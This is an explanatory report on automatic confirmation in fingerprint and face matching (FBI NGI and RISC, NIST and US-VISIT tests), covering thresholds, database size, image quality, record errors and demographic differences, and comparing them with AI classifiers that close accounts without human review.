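# Acting on a score without human review: automatic confirmation in fingerprint matching and in AI classifiers

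## The question and the basic terms

An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) is a database of fingerprints and the software that searches it. Police forces use these systems to check whether someone they have arrested already has a record, and welfare or licensing offices use them to stop people from enrolling twice. A search returns a score for each record that resembles the new prints. If the best score is high enough, many systems accept the match without anyone looking at the prints. A technician reviews the searches that the score does not settle.

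AI classifiers also return scores. A classifier is a model that sorts messages, files or accounts into categories, such as "breaks the rules" and "does not". The question is whether software may use that score to close someone's account or refuse a request without human review, as it uses a fingerprint score to settle a search. In both procedures, the software computes a number, compares it with a limit that somebody chose beforehand, and acts on the result. But the numbers come from different kinds of comparison, and having an account closed is usually worse for a person than having a wrong entry in a file.

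In fingerprint matching, a "lights-out" search runs without staff. *Characterization of Latent Print "Lights-Out" Modes for Automated Fingerprint Identification Systems (AFIS)* (Dvornychenko, Meagher and Garris, 2014) says the term had been around for many years and generally meant "no human intervention is involved". The Latent Print AFIS Interoperability Working Group's *Glossary of AFIS Terms* (2012), written jointly by US agencies and vendors, requires only that nobody intervene at verification, the step at which an examiner would otherwise confirm the match. *Defining AFIS Latent Print "Lights-Out"* (Meagher, 2009) quotes an even looser definition, "minimal or zero human assistance", from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests fingerprint software.

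In the strict sense, which is the one that matters for bans and refusals, lights-out processing is a search or decision that the machine completes with no person looking at it. Automatic confirmation is a narrower term for when the system accepts a match, or a classifier's finding, because its score is above a set threshold. A lights-out search can also end in an automatic "no match", which is not a confirmation.

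### Tenprints, latent prints and match scores

A tenprint is a set of prints that an official takes from a person's fingers, usually all ten. The working group's glossary describes the standard card, which holds fourteen impressions: each finger rolled from side to side, each thumb pressed flat, and the four fingers of each hand pressed down together. A latent print is a mark that someone leaves without meaning to, for example on a window frame at the scene of a burglary. It is often a smudged print of part of one finger, on a surface that adds its own patterns. At the outset, nobody knows who left it, and sometimes nobody knows which finger it came from.

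Lights-out processing developed around tenprints because they carry much more detail than latent prints. Dvornychenko and his co-authors asked whether latent searches could also run without people. They answered "not entirely", but thought software could take over much of the experts' work, and they laid out seven scenarios with increasing automation.

To compare two prints, the software first reduces each to its minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, and records each point's position and the direction of the ridge there. It then compares the two sets of points and computes a number called the match score. A higher score means a closer resemblance, but the score has no unit and is not a probability.

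NIST's *Friction Ridge Image and Features (FRIF) Technology Evaluation (TE)* (2026) shows that a match score means little on its own. NIST tested a search algorithm from the company NEC and calculated the score needed to limit wrong matches to at most one in 1,000 searches for people who were not on file. The required score was 806 for prints of two index fingers searched against a database of 1.6 million people, and 435 for flat impressions of all ten fingers searched against a database of 3 million. A score of 700 from the same software would therefore pass in the second search but fail in the first.

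A system's threshold is the score at which its decision changes. In slides on face recognition, Grother, a biometrics researcher at NIST, gives the example of a search that returns eight candidates, the best with a score of 3.142 and the next with 2.998. With a threshold of 3.0, the system reports the first candidate as the answer and drops the rest. With a threshold of zero, a human can review all eight. Grother calls the first policy lights-out identification and the second investigation. An agency can also combine them by setting two thresholds. The system then accepts scores above the upper threshold and dismisses those below the lower one, and a person decides about the scores in between, called the review band.

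Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a match or violation that the system declares where none exists. A false negative is a true match or violation that the system misses. NIST measures the two on separate groups of searches. It counts false positives by searching for people whose prints are not in the database, so any candidate above the threshold must be wrong. It counts false negatives by searching for people whose prints are in the database and checking how often their own record fails to come back with a high enough score. This works because NIST has ground truth, the correct answer for each search.

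Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. In the test with two index fingers, a threshold of 806 gave a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the software missed 0.04% of the people on file. Lowering the threshold to 627 halved the misses to 0.02% but raised the false positive rate tenfold, to 1%. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a miss and a wrong match each cause, which testing the software cannot determine.

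### One record or a whole database

A fingerprint reader at an office door has an easier task than a police search. The employee claims an identity, perhaps by presenting a card, and the software compares one print with that person's stored record. Specialists call this verification, or a one-to-one comparison. In identification, such as the police search, the software has to compare the print with every record on file because nobody has claimed an identity. Each record is another chance for a stranger's print to look similar enough to match.

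NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, written for face recognition, gives the arithmetic. Let FMR, the false match rate, be the chance that samples from two different people score above the threshold in a single comparison. If a search consists of N such comparisons, a false positive occurs unless every one of them stays below the threshold. The chance of a false positive in the whole search is therefore:

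1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When the false match rate (FMR) is far smaller than 1/N, the chance of at least one false match in a search of N people's records is roughly N × FMR. Suppose a matcher confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, which would be excellent for an office door. In a database of 1.6 million people, about 80% of searches for someone who is not on file would turn up at least one false match. Reducing that to 0.1% would require a matcher that confuses strangers only about once in 1.6 billion comparisons.

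The formula does not fit every product. According to NIST, most search algorithms make N separate comparisons, but a significant minority do not, and some of those keep their false positive rate steady as the database grows. Their error rates have to be measured by testing on a large database. In any case, an error rate from one-to-one comparisons cannot be applied to a search without accounting for the size of the database.

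Agencies can also search a short list. OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendation for the Use of Automated Biometric Identification Systems (ABIS)* (2026), a proposed US standard from a committee of forensic specialists, distinguishes an open search of the entire database from a closed search of a defined list of people. The list typically contains people investigators have already connected with the case, such as suspects or residents of the house where the crime occurred, and searching it creates far fewer chances of a coincidental match.

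### What a classifier score is

A classifier scores a single item rather than comparing two samples. Developers usually train it on many examples that people have labelled. It then gives each new message, file or account a number, called the classifier score, for how likely the item is to belong to a category. The score often runs from 0 to 1, so it looks more like a probability than a match score of 806 does.

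A score of 0.9 can be read as "90% likely" only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the cases it scores at 0.9 are true. Someone has to check the calibration against known cases.

Ground truth differs between fingerprint matching and classifying messages. Two prints either came from the same finger or did not, even if no one can tell which. But whether a message breaks a rule depends on what the rule covers and how a reader interprets the message, so two careful reviewers may disagree.

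### Why a low false positive rate is not enough

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and 1,000 of them break the rules. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are true violations, is 0.1%. A classifier catches 900 of the 1,000 violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that break the rules | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
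| Accounts that keep the rules | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| All accounts | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 1,899 accounts, 900 of them correctly, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 47%. If the platform closed every flagged account without human review, more than half of the closed accounts would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

Nothing has gone amiss with the classifier. The false positive rate is a share of the innocent accounts, and there are 999 of those for every guilty one, so a tiny share of them is still a crowd. In general:

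precision = (share caught × base rate) ÷ (share caught × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Catching more offenders would hardly raise precision, since a classifier that found all 1,000 would reach only 50%. To reach 99% while still catching 900, the classifier could flag only about nine innocent accounts in the million, so its false positive rate would have to be about 110 times lower.

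NIST's fingerprint test is a good comparison because its false positive rate is also 0.1% at a threshold of 806. NIST ran about 30,000 searches with pairs of index fingers, and roughly a third of the people were in the database. The software would find about 9,996 of the 10,000 people on file and return a wrong match for about 20 of the other 20,000. About 99.8% of its hits would be right, leaving aside searches in which a stranger's record scores high alongside the true one. If only one in 1,000 of the people searched were on file, about half of the hits would be wrong with the same software and threshold.

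NIST chose the one-third share, and real agencies will see other shares. The base rate is high for a police force that books many repeat offenders and low for a platform that scans every account for a rare offence. If the platform uses the police force's threshold, it cannot be as confident that a score above it is a correct match.

### A link, a referral or an action

A score above the threshold can trigger different actions. The mildest is linking two records, as in a tenprint search, which OSAC says is typically used to connect a new record with existing ones or to establish a new identity. In the booking procedure Meagher outlines, the software determines whether there is a hit, then updates an old record or creates a new one without human intervention. If the case later requires testimony about the record, an examiner compares all the fingers and verifies that they belong to the same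 person.

Wrong links do occur, and OSAC warns that a database may over time hold records of different people under a single identity. It recommends searching the records against one another to find such errors. The agency can repair them because it still has both sets of prints.

A referral sends the case to a person to decide. OSAC treats automated latent print results as referrals. An agency may release them before a qualified examiner has reviewed them, but only as preliminary results, with a warning that they are for investigation and "not sufficient for arrests, warrants, or charges". They must not contain the words "source identification", which OSAC reserves for an examiner's opinion. Similarly, under face recognition guidance from the US Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Department of Homeland Security, police should use a candidate from a search as an investigative lead and never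 as the sole basis for identification or probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest.

An action is something done to a person, such as arresting them, closing their account or refusing their request. When software closes an account because of a score, a false positive harms the owner immediately, and a person checks the decision afterwards only if the owner complains and somebody reads the complaint. Refusing a request usually does less harm, although the person who made it may have no way to find out why it was refused.

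In practice, a link or a referral can become an action. A link is harmless only while nobody relies on it. If a licensing office turns down an applicant because the software attached a stranger's criminal record to the application, the link has become an action, whatever the agency that made it intended. A referral also becomes an action if the moderator approves every case. A platform that cites lights-out fingerprint matching as a precedent for automatic bans is therefore comparing an action with what is, for tenprints, mostly a link. For latent prints, where a match can put a person under suspicion of a crime, OSAC still wants an examiner's work before anyone makes an arrest.

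## How fingerprint searches are answered without an examiner

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) keeps the national fingerprint file of the United States in its Next Generation Identification (NGI) system. Police send the FBI the prints of people they arrest, and other agencies send the prints of people who need a background check, such as new federal employees. By June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *FBI seeks industry input on biometric algorithms for NGI modernization*, the file held 200 million records and the FBI was running more than 5.2 million searches a month. Examiners see only a small share of these searches.

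### From the scanner to the answer

A typical search starts when a booking officer scans an arrested person's ten fingers and sends the images to the central system. The system first checks whether it can use the submission, including the text that comes with the prints. Staff once reviewed this text by hand in 98% of transactions. After the FBI automated the step in July 2007, only about 15% still needed a person. The automatic check took about 0.7 seconds on average, compared with 16.1 seconds for the manual one.

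The images can also be faulty. The FBI (2025) lists common problems such as overlaid prints, "ghost" images and flat impressions that an agency submitted as rolled ones. Sometimes the fingers are in the wrong order. The FBI's *Next Generation Identification (NGI) Monthly Fact Sheet* (2017) gives overall monthly reject rates of 1.45% to 1.93% for the first five months of that year. Rejecting bad images mainly prevents false "no match" answers, because a smudged print can score low even against a clean print of the same finger.

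The software then sorts the prints by their general pattern, uses the pattern to narrow the file, extracts the minutiae and compares them with those of the remaining records. Meagher lists the steps in this order in his outline of a lights-out booking search. Narrowing the file saves time, but if the software gets the pattern wrong, it may exclude the true record from the search, which will then miss it at any score threshold.

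The search returns a list of candidates with their scores. For tenprints, the list is usually empty or contains one candidate, because two people's full sets of prints seldom score as similar. If the best score falls in the review band, an examiner compares the prints. Otherwise the system automatically updates the person's record or creates a new one. The agency that sent the prints then receives the result.

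A high score may not be enough for an automatic answer. OSAC advises agencies to write down which submissions the system may process without an examiner, and suggests criteria such as the type of record, the capture device, the image quality, the number of minutiae and any amputated or bandaged fingers. It also recommends that after a "no hit", the agency search again with whatever else it has, such as palm prints, a photograph or a name and date of birth, before it creates a new identity. If one of these searches finds the person, an examiner can compare the tenprints by hand and link the records.

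### How many searches run without an examiner

Before the FBI digitised its file in the 1990s, as many as 500 trained examiners worked around the clock, and the backlog peaked at a million submissions. Gary Stroupe, an FBI program analyst, said in Federal News Network's *Automated fingerprint matching at FBI allows employees to shift to higher-value work* that the better algorithms of NGI, which dates from 2014, let the FBI process up to 95% of its 180,000 daily submissions "lights-out", or without an examiner. He said that over a few years the FBI reduced the staff doing this work from 400–500 people to fewer than 100.

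The article is undated but probably comes from around 2020. Its figure of nearly 200,000 submissions a day fits fiscal year 2019, when the FBI processed more than 69 million, or about 190,000 a day (FBI, *Minutes Criminal Justice Information Services Advisory Policy Board*, 2020). In September 2021, Biometric Update's *NGI delivers faster results from more biometric modalities with no shopping mall* reported on a talk by Stroupe. By then he held a more senior post, and the pandemic had reduced the volume to about 117,000 checks a day.

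The share that examiners handle has since fallen further. In July 2024 the FBI put it at less than 3%, as Biometric Update's *FBI biometric fingerprint lab gets a party on its 100th birthday* reported. Ormerod (2023), in *Biometric Way Ahead*, gives a total of 62.5 million submissions for fiscal year 2022, and 3% of that would be about 1.9 million. Christopher Wray, the FBI's director at the time, said that the staff of its biometric section process nearly two million fingerprints a year. He may have meant the submissions that examiners handle, since the whole system processes far more.

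Better matching software made much of this possible. According to Salem Press, new algorithms raised the accuracy of tenprint matching from 92.6% to 99.6% and reduced the need for manual review by 90%. If software separates true matches from false ones more clearly, fewer scores fall in the review band, so an agency can employ fewer examiners without accepting weaker matches.

Stroupe's account also includes a 20% cut in the unit's workforce, which does not fit a fall from at least 400 people to under 100 unless it refers to a single round of transfers. The FBI did not dismiss these people, and many moved to updating the criminal histories in the database, where a backlog remained because states still sent the information on paper. Stroupe called this the important side of the work, since a police officer or employer wants to know what the person has done. Even a correct match can mislead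 them if the record is outdated.

The "95% lights-out" figure covers automatic "no match" answers as well as matches, so it does not mean that 95% of matches were confirmed automatically. The "no match" answers may well be the majority. In January 2017 about 71% of submissions were civil, and most people who apply for a job or a licence presumably have no criminal record to find. Neither the 95% nor the 3% figure separates matches from "no match" answers or measures how many answers were right.

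### Red, yellow and green at the roadside

A full search needs all ten fingers and takes several minutes, which is little use to an officer who has stopped someone on the street. The FBI built the Repository for Individuals of Special Concern (RISC) for such encounters. It is a smaller file of wanted persons, registered sex offenders and known or suspected terrorists, and the FBI began piloting searches of it in November 2007. The officer scans two to ten fingers with a mobile device, and the system is supposed to answer within ten seconds without human involvement. In January 2017 the average was six seconds.

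The system returns one of four answers, which the FBI's *Integrated Automated Fingerprint Identification System (IAFIS)/Next Generation Identification (NGI) Repository for Individuals*, a privacy assessment from January 2012, defines as follows:

| Answer | Meaning | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Red | A highly probable match | The category (such as "wanted person"), name, FBI number, photos if the officer asks for them, and any safety warnings |
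| Yellow | A possible match, below the confidence level for red | Similar details about the candidate or candidates |
| Green | No viable candidate in RISC | A reminder that other files may still hold a record |
| Reject | Images too poor to search | No search result |

Two thresholds separate red, yellow and green answers, and no examiner reviews the yellow ones, which fall between the thresholds. A yellow answer goes back to the officer's agency and usually on to the officer, who has to judge from a photo and a few personal details whether the candidate is the person in front of them. States may choose to pass on only red and green answers.

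The FBI's specification requires the system to return the correct candidate at least 98% of the time when that person is in the RISC file. It does not limit how often someone who is not in the file may get a red or yellow answer, and it does not require the correct candidate to come back as red.

The number of false matches depends on where the thresholds are set. The FBI wrote that it was adjusting them to keep the answers accurate while giving officers enough red and green answers to act on. An endnote reports that the FBI later checked the answers to more than 500,000 pilot requests and found no false positives among the top two candidates. Of the yellow answers, 90% included a valid identification.

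The report of zero false positives is hard to reconcile with the 90% figure. If 90% of the yellow answers included the right person, the other 10% offered only wrong ones, and the assessment itself counts a mistaken "possible match" as a false positive. The zero makes sense only if it leaves out yellow answers. The 90% also means that the threshold for red was strict, since most people whose searches came back yellow were on file. A lower threshold would have turned many of these yellow answers into correct red ones, at the risk of some wrong ones.

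The FBI reserved the term "positive identification" for the result of a complete tenprint search or a match that a trained examiner had confirmed, so even a red answer does not qualify. Agencies that use RISC may not take any law enforcement action based on its answer alone, and the officer must find other information that supports the match. This rule is part of the agencies' agreements with the FBI, and every red and yellow answer includes a reminder of it.

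Some of the information that arrives with a red answer cannot help the officer check the match. The system uses the matched record's FBI number to look up warrants and warnings in a second database, so if the fingerprint match is wrong, they will be about the wrong person too. A photograph is more useful because the officer can compare it with the person's face.

The same colour can also mean different things depending on which file was searched. According to guidance from the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), officers in the state send one submission and get two answers, one from a search of the state's entire criminal history file and one from the FBI's search of RISC alone. Someone with an old conviction who is not wanted for anything could therefore come back red from Texas and green from the FBI, and both answers would be correct. An officer who took the red to mean "wanted" would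 be wrong, even though the software had identified the person correctly.

Mobile searching has grown a great deal since the pilot. Officers ran about 66,000 RISC searches in January 2017. The FBI's 2026 notice to vendors lists a "Rapid Ten Print" file with 10 million records and 800,000 searches a month. If this is RISC under another name, monthly searches have grown about twelvefold since January 2017.

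### Why latent prints still go to an examiner

According to the same notice, the FBI runs about 24,800 latent searches a month, or one for every 210 tenprint searches. A latent search takes far more work than a tenprint search. In January 2017, the average response time for the computer's part alone was 40 to 48 minutes, depending on the type of search.

Much of the human work comes before the search. The National Academies wrote in 2009 that algorithms which work well on tenprint cards are worse than the human eye at spotting features in poor images, so examiners had to mark or adjust the features of a latent print by hand. In a study summarised by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, only 44.8% of the latent prints that examiners looked at had enough usable detail to enter into a system. About a fifth of the 11,812 prints they entered led to a possible match, or fewer than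 one in ten of all the prints examined.

OSAC warns that a large database is most likely to produce a convincing wrong candidate when the latent print has few features or poor quality. A smudged fragment of one finger gives the software fewer chances to rule out the wrong person than ten clean prints do.

Examiners also do several jobs, and software could take over some without the others. In the usual process that Meagher describes, a latent print expert decides which prints to search, sets their orientation, marks the minutiae, compares the candidates and reaches a conclusion, which a second expert verifies. In one of his automated versions, a crime scene investigator with no training in classifying fingerprints scans the print and starts the search. The software finds the features and uses a threshold to decide the identification, which a second matching program checks. An expert only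 sends the report and testifies in court, and would have to defend an identification that no person had made.

When Meagher presented these versions in 2009, no agency was running a lights-out latent matcher, and NIST considered full automation too large a single step. Dvornychenko and colleagues later suggested that comparing the levels of automation properly would require a good cost-benefit model. Costs and benefits are easier to calculate for tenprints, because the volume is enormous and few cases are doubtful.

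*Next Generation Identification system*, a study of the FBI's latent matching algorithm, found that the best sign of a correct first candidate was the gap between its score and the second candidate's. When the gap was 1,200 or more, the first candidate was correct in 99.3% of trials. That percentage depends on the share of trial prints with a true match on file, which may be lower in casework. The study proposed using the finding for additional quality checks in casework.

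OSAC recommends, but does not require, that automated latent results be treated only as leads, insufficient for arrests, warrants or charges. The warning against arrests uses "should", OSAC's term for a recommendation, rather than "shall", its term for a requirement. "Shall" does apply to telling recipients that a result is preliminary and to avoiding the words "source identification". The document is still a proposed standard, and it addresses the laboratories that issue the results, so it has little control over whether a detective makes an arrest on a lead.

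A RISC check searches a person's fingerprints against both the watchlist and the file of unsolved latent prints. The officer gets the watchlist result within seconds, but a hit in the latent file goes only to the agency that submitted the latent print, which can have an examiner compare the two prints before anyone acts. The FBI withheld latent hits from the officer because a false one might expose the person to an unwarranted police response on the spot.

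### Whom a wrong answer harms

Whether an automatic "match" or an automatic "no match" is the more dangerous answer depends on what the agency is searching for.

| Search | Who suffers from a wrong "match" | Who suffers from a wrong "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | The applicant, who may lose a job or licence over a stranger's record | The employer, and the people the applicant will deal with |
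| Watchlist check | The person stopped, who may face questioning or detention | The officer and the public |
| Search for duplicate enrolments | An honest applicant who appears to have enrolled already | The agency, and whoever pays for the second benefit or licence |

In all three searches, an innocent person hopes for "no match", so automating that answer helps most of the people searched. They get their result in minutes instead of waiting for an examiner. The FBI similarly says that a green answer from RISC may spare someone prolonged police attention. Before mobile fingerprint checks, officers in the field could search only by details such as name and date of birth, so a person could come under suspicion because their details matched a wanted criminal's.

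A wrong "no match" usually harms people who never learn that a search took place. The FBI's *Catching Terrorists and Criminals* (2008) describes a man whom Florida police arrested for loitering. Within five minutes of sending his prints, they learned he was wanted in California on murder charges. If the search had missed his record, they might have let him go. Even small losses of accuracy matter because the FBI runs so many searches. Stroupe said in 2021 that a 3% drop, which he associated with contactless fingerprint scanners, would add up to "a lot of misses".

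Some people deliberately alter their fingerprints to cause a miss. Ormerod reports that the FBI encounters such prints in connection with deportation, major drug offences and violent crime. Someone who damages their own fingertips only needs to bring their score against their own record below the threshold, after which a lights-out system may open a new, clean record for them. Since December 2017 the FBI has used a separate algorithm to flag prints that may have been altered, because a low match score does not distinguish a new person from someone who has altered their prints.

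A wrong match can cause errors in later searches. Some systems keep one composite record per person, made of the best impression of each finger from every time the person was fingerprinted. If such a system links a stranger's prints to the record, the stranger's clearer impressions could replace the person's own. Later searches would then compare new prints with a mixture of two people's prints, and the person might no longer match their own record.

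An agency can automate one answer and leave the other to an examiner. OSAC lists the type of decision, "hit" or "no hit", among the things to consider when choosing thresholds for automatic processing. For example, a licensing office could let the software clear applicants with low scores and have an examiner confirm every hit before refusing anyone. According to an endnote in the RISC assessment, the FBI typically had an examiner look at the records after the system found a match, and still did so in January 2012.

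## What determines the error rate above a threshold

In 2004, US border officers scanned both index fingers of arriving visa holders, and a system called IDENT searched for each pair in a file of earlier prints. The software could clear a traveller without human review, but an examiner reviewed any candidate match it returned. *Matching Performance for the US-VISIT IDENT System Using Flat Fingerprints* (Wilson, Garris and Watson, 2004) reports a test of the system for NIST. Newer software is far more accurate, but the test is still useful because it separates the effects of the threshold, file size, image quality and mistakes in the records.

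### What a higher threshold costs

The researchers searched for 60,000 pairs of index fingers in a file of 6 million people from the State Department's Mexican visa programme. The matching took about six days of computing.

The software scored each finger separately. A person on file became a candidate if the better finger scored above 1300, or if the two scores added up to more than 1880. Scores of 1350 and 100 would pass on the better finger alone, and 1000 and 900 would pass on their sum, but 1200 and 600 would fail both tests. Accepting a high score on one finger helps people whose other print is smudged, but it also allows a stranger to match on a single finger that happens to look similar.

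With these thresholds, the system found 95.9% of the people who were on file and returned a false candidate for 0.31% of those who were not. The researchers recommended raising the thresholds to 1400 and 2025. The system then found 95.3% of the people on file, and the false positive rate fell to 0.08%. The table applies both sets of rates to 100,000 travellers, assuming 1,000 are on file.

| Thresholds (one finger, both fingers) | On file and found | On file but missed | Not on file, false candidate | Share of hits that are correct |
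|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1300, 1880 | 959 | 41 | 307 | 76% |
| 1400, 2025 | 953 | 47 | 79 | 92% |

The higher thresholds prevent false matches for 228 people but miss six more people who are on file. That seems like a good trade, though less so if the file is a watchlist and one of the six is dangerous. It also depends on the share of travellers who are on file. If that share were above about 28%, as it might be when most visitors have come before, the additional misses would outnumber the false matches prevented.

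The change in thresholds lost so few true matches because strangers' scores become rare very quickly as the score rises, while most true matches score well above either pair of thresholds. Most of the people the system missed did not score near the threshold, so lowering it slightly would have recovered few of them.

The two errors also had different consequences. A false candidate meant that the traveller had to wait in secondary inspection while an examiner compared the prints. If the software returned no candidate, the traveller went through without an examiner's review, so the fully automatic decision was to let someone pass.

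Because examiners reviewed the candidates, the operators could count false positives in daily use, but they had no way of knowing whom the system had missed.

### Database size

The researchers tested the effect of file size by deleting strangers' records at random from the search results, halving the file repeatedly until only the true matches remained. The false positive rate fell in proportion to the size of the file, and the share of people found did not change. With 3 million records instead of 6 million, the original thresholds would have produced a false candidate for about 0.16% of people who were not on file.

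The approximation N × FMR predicts this straight line. Dividing 0.31% by 6 million gives one false match in about 1.9 billion comparisons between two people. NIST tested IDENT on at most 6 million records, but if the line continued, a file of 200 million, the size of the FBI's, would produce a false candidate in about 10% of searches for people not on file. The higher thresholds would reduce this to about 2.6%, still many people at the FBI's volume of searches. In 2003, NIST, the Attorney General and the Secretary of State had already recommended to Congress that background searches use all ten fingers.

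If an agency tests its threshold once and never adjusts it, its false positives will rise as more people are added to its fingerprint file, even if the software stays the same.

A classifier that scores everything a person sends can accumulate errors much as a fingerprint search does when it compares a print with many others on file. Suppose one harmless message in 100,000 scores high enough to trigger a ban. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages then has about a 1% chance of losing their account, if the errors are independent. An error rate per message that looks excellent in a test would therefore still be unacceptable to the people using the service.

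### Image quality

Cogent, which made the matcher, also supplied software that graded the image quality of each print from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). With false positives held at 1%, the system found 99% of people with the best images and only 53% of those with the worst. Raising the thresholds had lowered the share of people found by 0.6 percentage points, so image quality made far more difference than a slight adjustment to the threshold could. Wilson and colleagues concluded that image quality was the most important single factor in a fingerprint system's performance.

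A clear new print is of little use if the old one in the file is a smudge. To grade a whole search, the researchers took the worse of the new and old prints for each finger, then used the grade of the better finger:

search quality = min(max(right new, right old), max(left new, left old))

Because 1 is the best grade, "max" gives the grade of the worse print for each finger, and "min" gives the grade of the better finger. Suppose a traveller's new right print has grade 1 and the old one has grade 8, while the left prints have grades 3 and 4. The right finger counts as 8 and the left as 4, so the search has quality 4. If both old prints had grade 8, the search would be in the worst group however carefully the officer took the new ones, so one careless enrolment can spoil a person's searches for years.

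The mix of print grades also changes a system's overall accuracy. In the visa data, about 25% of prints had the best grade and 10% had the worst. In prints from a pilot project in Ohio, the shares were about 45% and 3%, and the same system found 98% of people. A buyer who saw only the Ohio result would expect less than half the miss rate found in the visa data.

Accuracy differed even between the left and right index fingers of the same people. In one-to-one comparisons of single prints, with false positives at 0.01%, the software recognised 97.5% of right index fingers and 95.3% of left ones. The right prints tended to be clearer, but nobody had a firm explanation for that. An agency can retake a poor print or adjust the threshold to the image quality, but a single accuracy figure does not show when either is needed.

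### Wrong labels

The researchers also had to check whether the records identified people correctly. The compilers of the visa data had used names and locations to identify about 274,000 people with more than one set of prints. If one woman had two identity numbers, the software might correctly match her two records, and the test would count the match as a false positive.

Wilson and colleagues used the matcher to find suspicious pairs of records and had people check them. They selected a pair if the software failed to return a record labeled as the same person's, or if it gave a combined score above 1400 to records labeled as different people's. They chose 1400 because it produced about 600 cases for every 6,000 searches, which was as many as the examiners could review in the time available. The two examiners, both retired from the FBI, judged each pair without knowing whether it was labeled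 as the same person's.

In one batch of 6,000 searches, they found 99 cases in which prints supposedly from different people came from the same person, and six in which supposed matches came from different people. They could not settle another 23 cases, nearly all because the print quality was too poor.

After NIST used examiners' findings to correct the data, the measured false positive rate fell from 1.5% to 0.09%, with the software and thresholds unchanged. (The thresholds were the recommended 1400 and 2025, for which the study elsewhere gives a rate of 0.08%.) Most of the false positives removed by the correction were correct matches that had been counted as errors because the records were wrong.

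The method missed cases in which the records wrongly paired two people and the software also matched them, because nobody reviewed the pair and the test counted it as a success. The researchers tried another way of selecting cases for review and got the same corrections except for two in 6,000 searches. If those two were real errors, they amounted to 0.03% of searches, which is more than a third of a false positive rate of 0.08%.

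Face recognition has the same problem. Grother describes searches of 12 million police photographs in which some supposed strangers scored as high as true matches, partly because some people were on file under two identities and partly because twins and siblings look alike. A platform has a similar problem if it tests a classifier against moderators' past decisions. If the moderators wrongly labelled 1% of harmless messages as violations, the platform could not use those labels to establish a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would have to recheck the disputed cases, as NIST did.

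### Mistakes in the records and modern accuracy

The errors that NIST's examiners looked for included clerical mistakes. Staff had given one person several identity numbers, swapped the left and right fingers, or scanned the wrong finger. Such mistakes also occur in larger sets of prints. *Fingerprint Vendor Technology Evaluation*, by Watson, Fiumara and colleagues, reports NIST's later test of software from 18 participants. It shows examples of flipped images of single fingers and whole hands, and lists swapped finger positions.

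If a clerk files someone's prints under the wrong name, the software will match that person's next prints correctly, with a high score, but return another person's name and history. This can happen even with ten clear prints, and raising the threshold would not help, because the prints do match. For one-to-one checks, Wilson and colleagues expected clerical errors to be more common than matcher errors.

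Fingerprint matching has become much more accurate. In a file of 1.6 million people, IDENT's original thresholds would have given a false positive rate of about 0.08%, and the system would have missed 4.1% of those on file. In NIST's recent test, NEC's software missed only 0.04% with a file of that size and a similar false positive rate. The miss rate was roughly a hundred times lower, but the two tests used different prints, so some of the improvement may be due to better images.

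The condition of the records matters more as software improves. In the 6,000 searches that examiners checked in 2004, about one search in 60 found a person recorded under a second identity. If a modern file had duplicates at the same rate, they would outnumber the matches that current software misses by about 40 to one.

### One threshold for different groups of people

An overall error rate can also hide large differences between groups. The best current evidence comes from face recognition. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a system uses one fixed threshold because it usually cannot change its settings to suit the person in the photograph. If the software tends to give pairs of strangers from one group higher scores than pairs from another, a larger share of the first group's pairs will score above the threshold and be wrongly matched.

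According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, face recognition software can produce more false positives for a group when the developer trained it on too few faces from that group. This happens even with excellent photographs, because false positives occur mainly when different people's faces are similar. Misses depend more on photography. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height can catch very tall or very short people at an awkward angle. Better cameras would therefore reduce the differences between groups in misses but might not reduce the differences in false positives.

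NIST searched a file of about 350,000 people for matches to photographs of people from four regions. With one algorithm, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

Some of the difference comes from the makeup of the file. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had more chances to resemble someone in her own group. If false positives rise in proportion to the size of the group, this explains a factor of about 3.4 and leaves a factor of about 60. The file held only 10,675 West African women, so the same adjustment raises their difference from a factor of 19 to about 50. These figures are rough because people had different numbers of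 photographs in the file, but they suggest that the software caused most of the difference.

### The British police database

British police use face recognition to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software, made by Cognitec, for the UK interior ministry (the Home Office). The laboratory photographed 401 people and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided evenly between men and women of three ethnic groups.

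Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The differences appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold and searched for people who were not on file.

| Threshold | True matches found, all groups | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
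| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false positive rate was 2.7%, but this does not describe White people or Black women well. The rate among Black men was only 0.4%, so a single rate for all Black people would also be misleading. The ratios between groups are uncertain because the White rate is based on very few errors, and they also depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 shrank the gap between the Black and White rates from 39 percentage points to about 5, but increased the ratio between them from about 4 to more than 100.

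Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed the false positives but made the system miss some groups more often than others. It had found about 99% of people in each group at 0.80, but at 0.90 it found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people. In a criminal investigation, a miss may help the person the police are looking for. If the same software opened doors or confirmed identities for benefit claims, it would wrongly reject Black people more often than White or Asian people.

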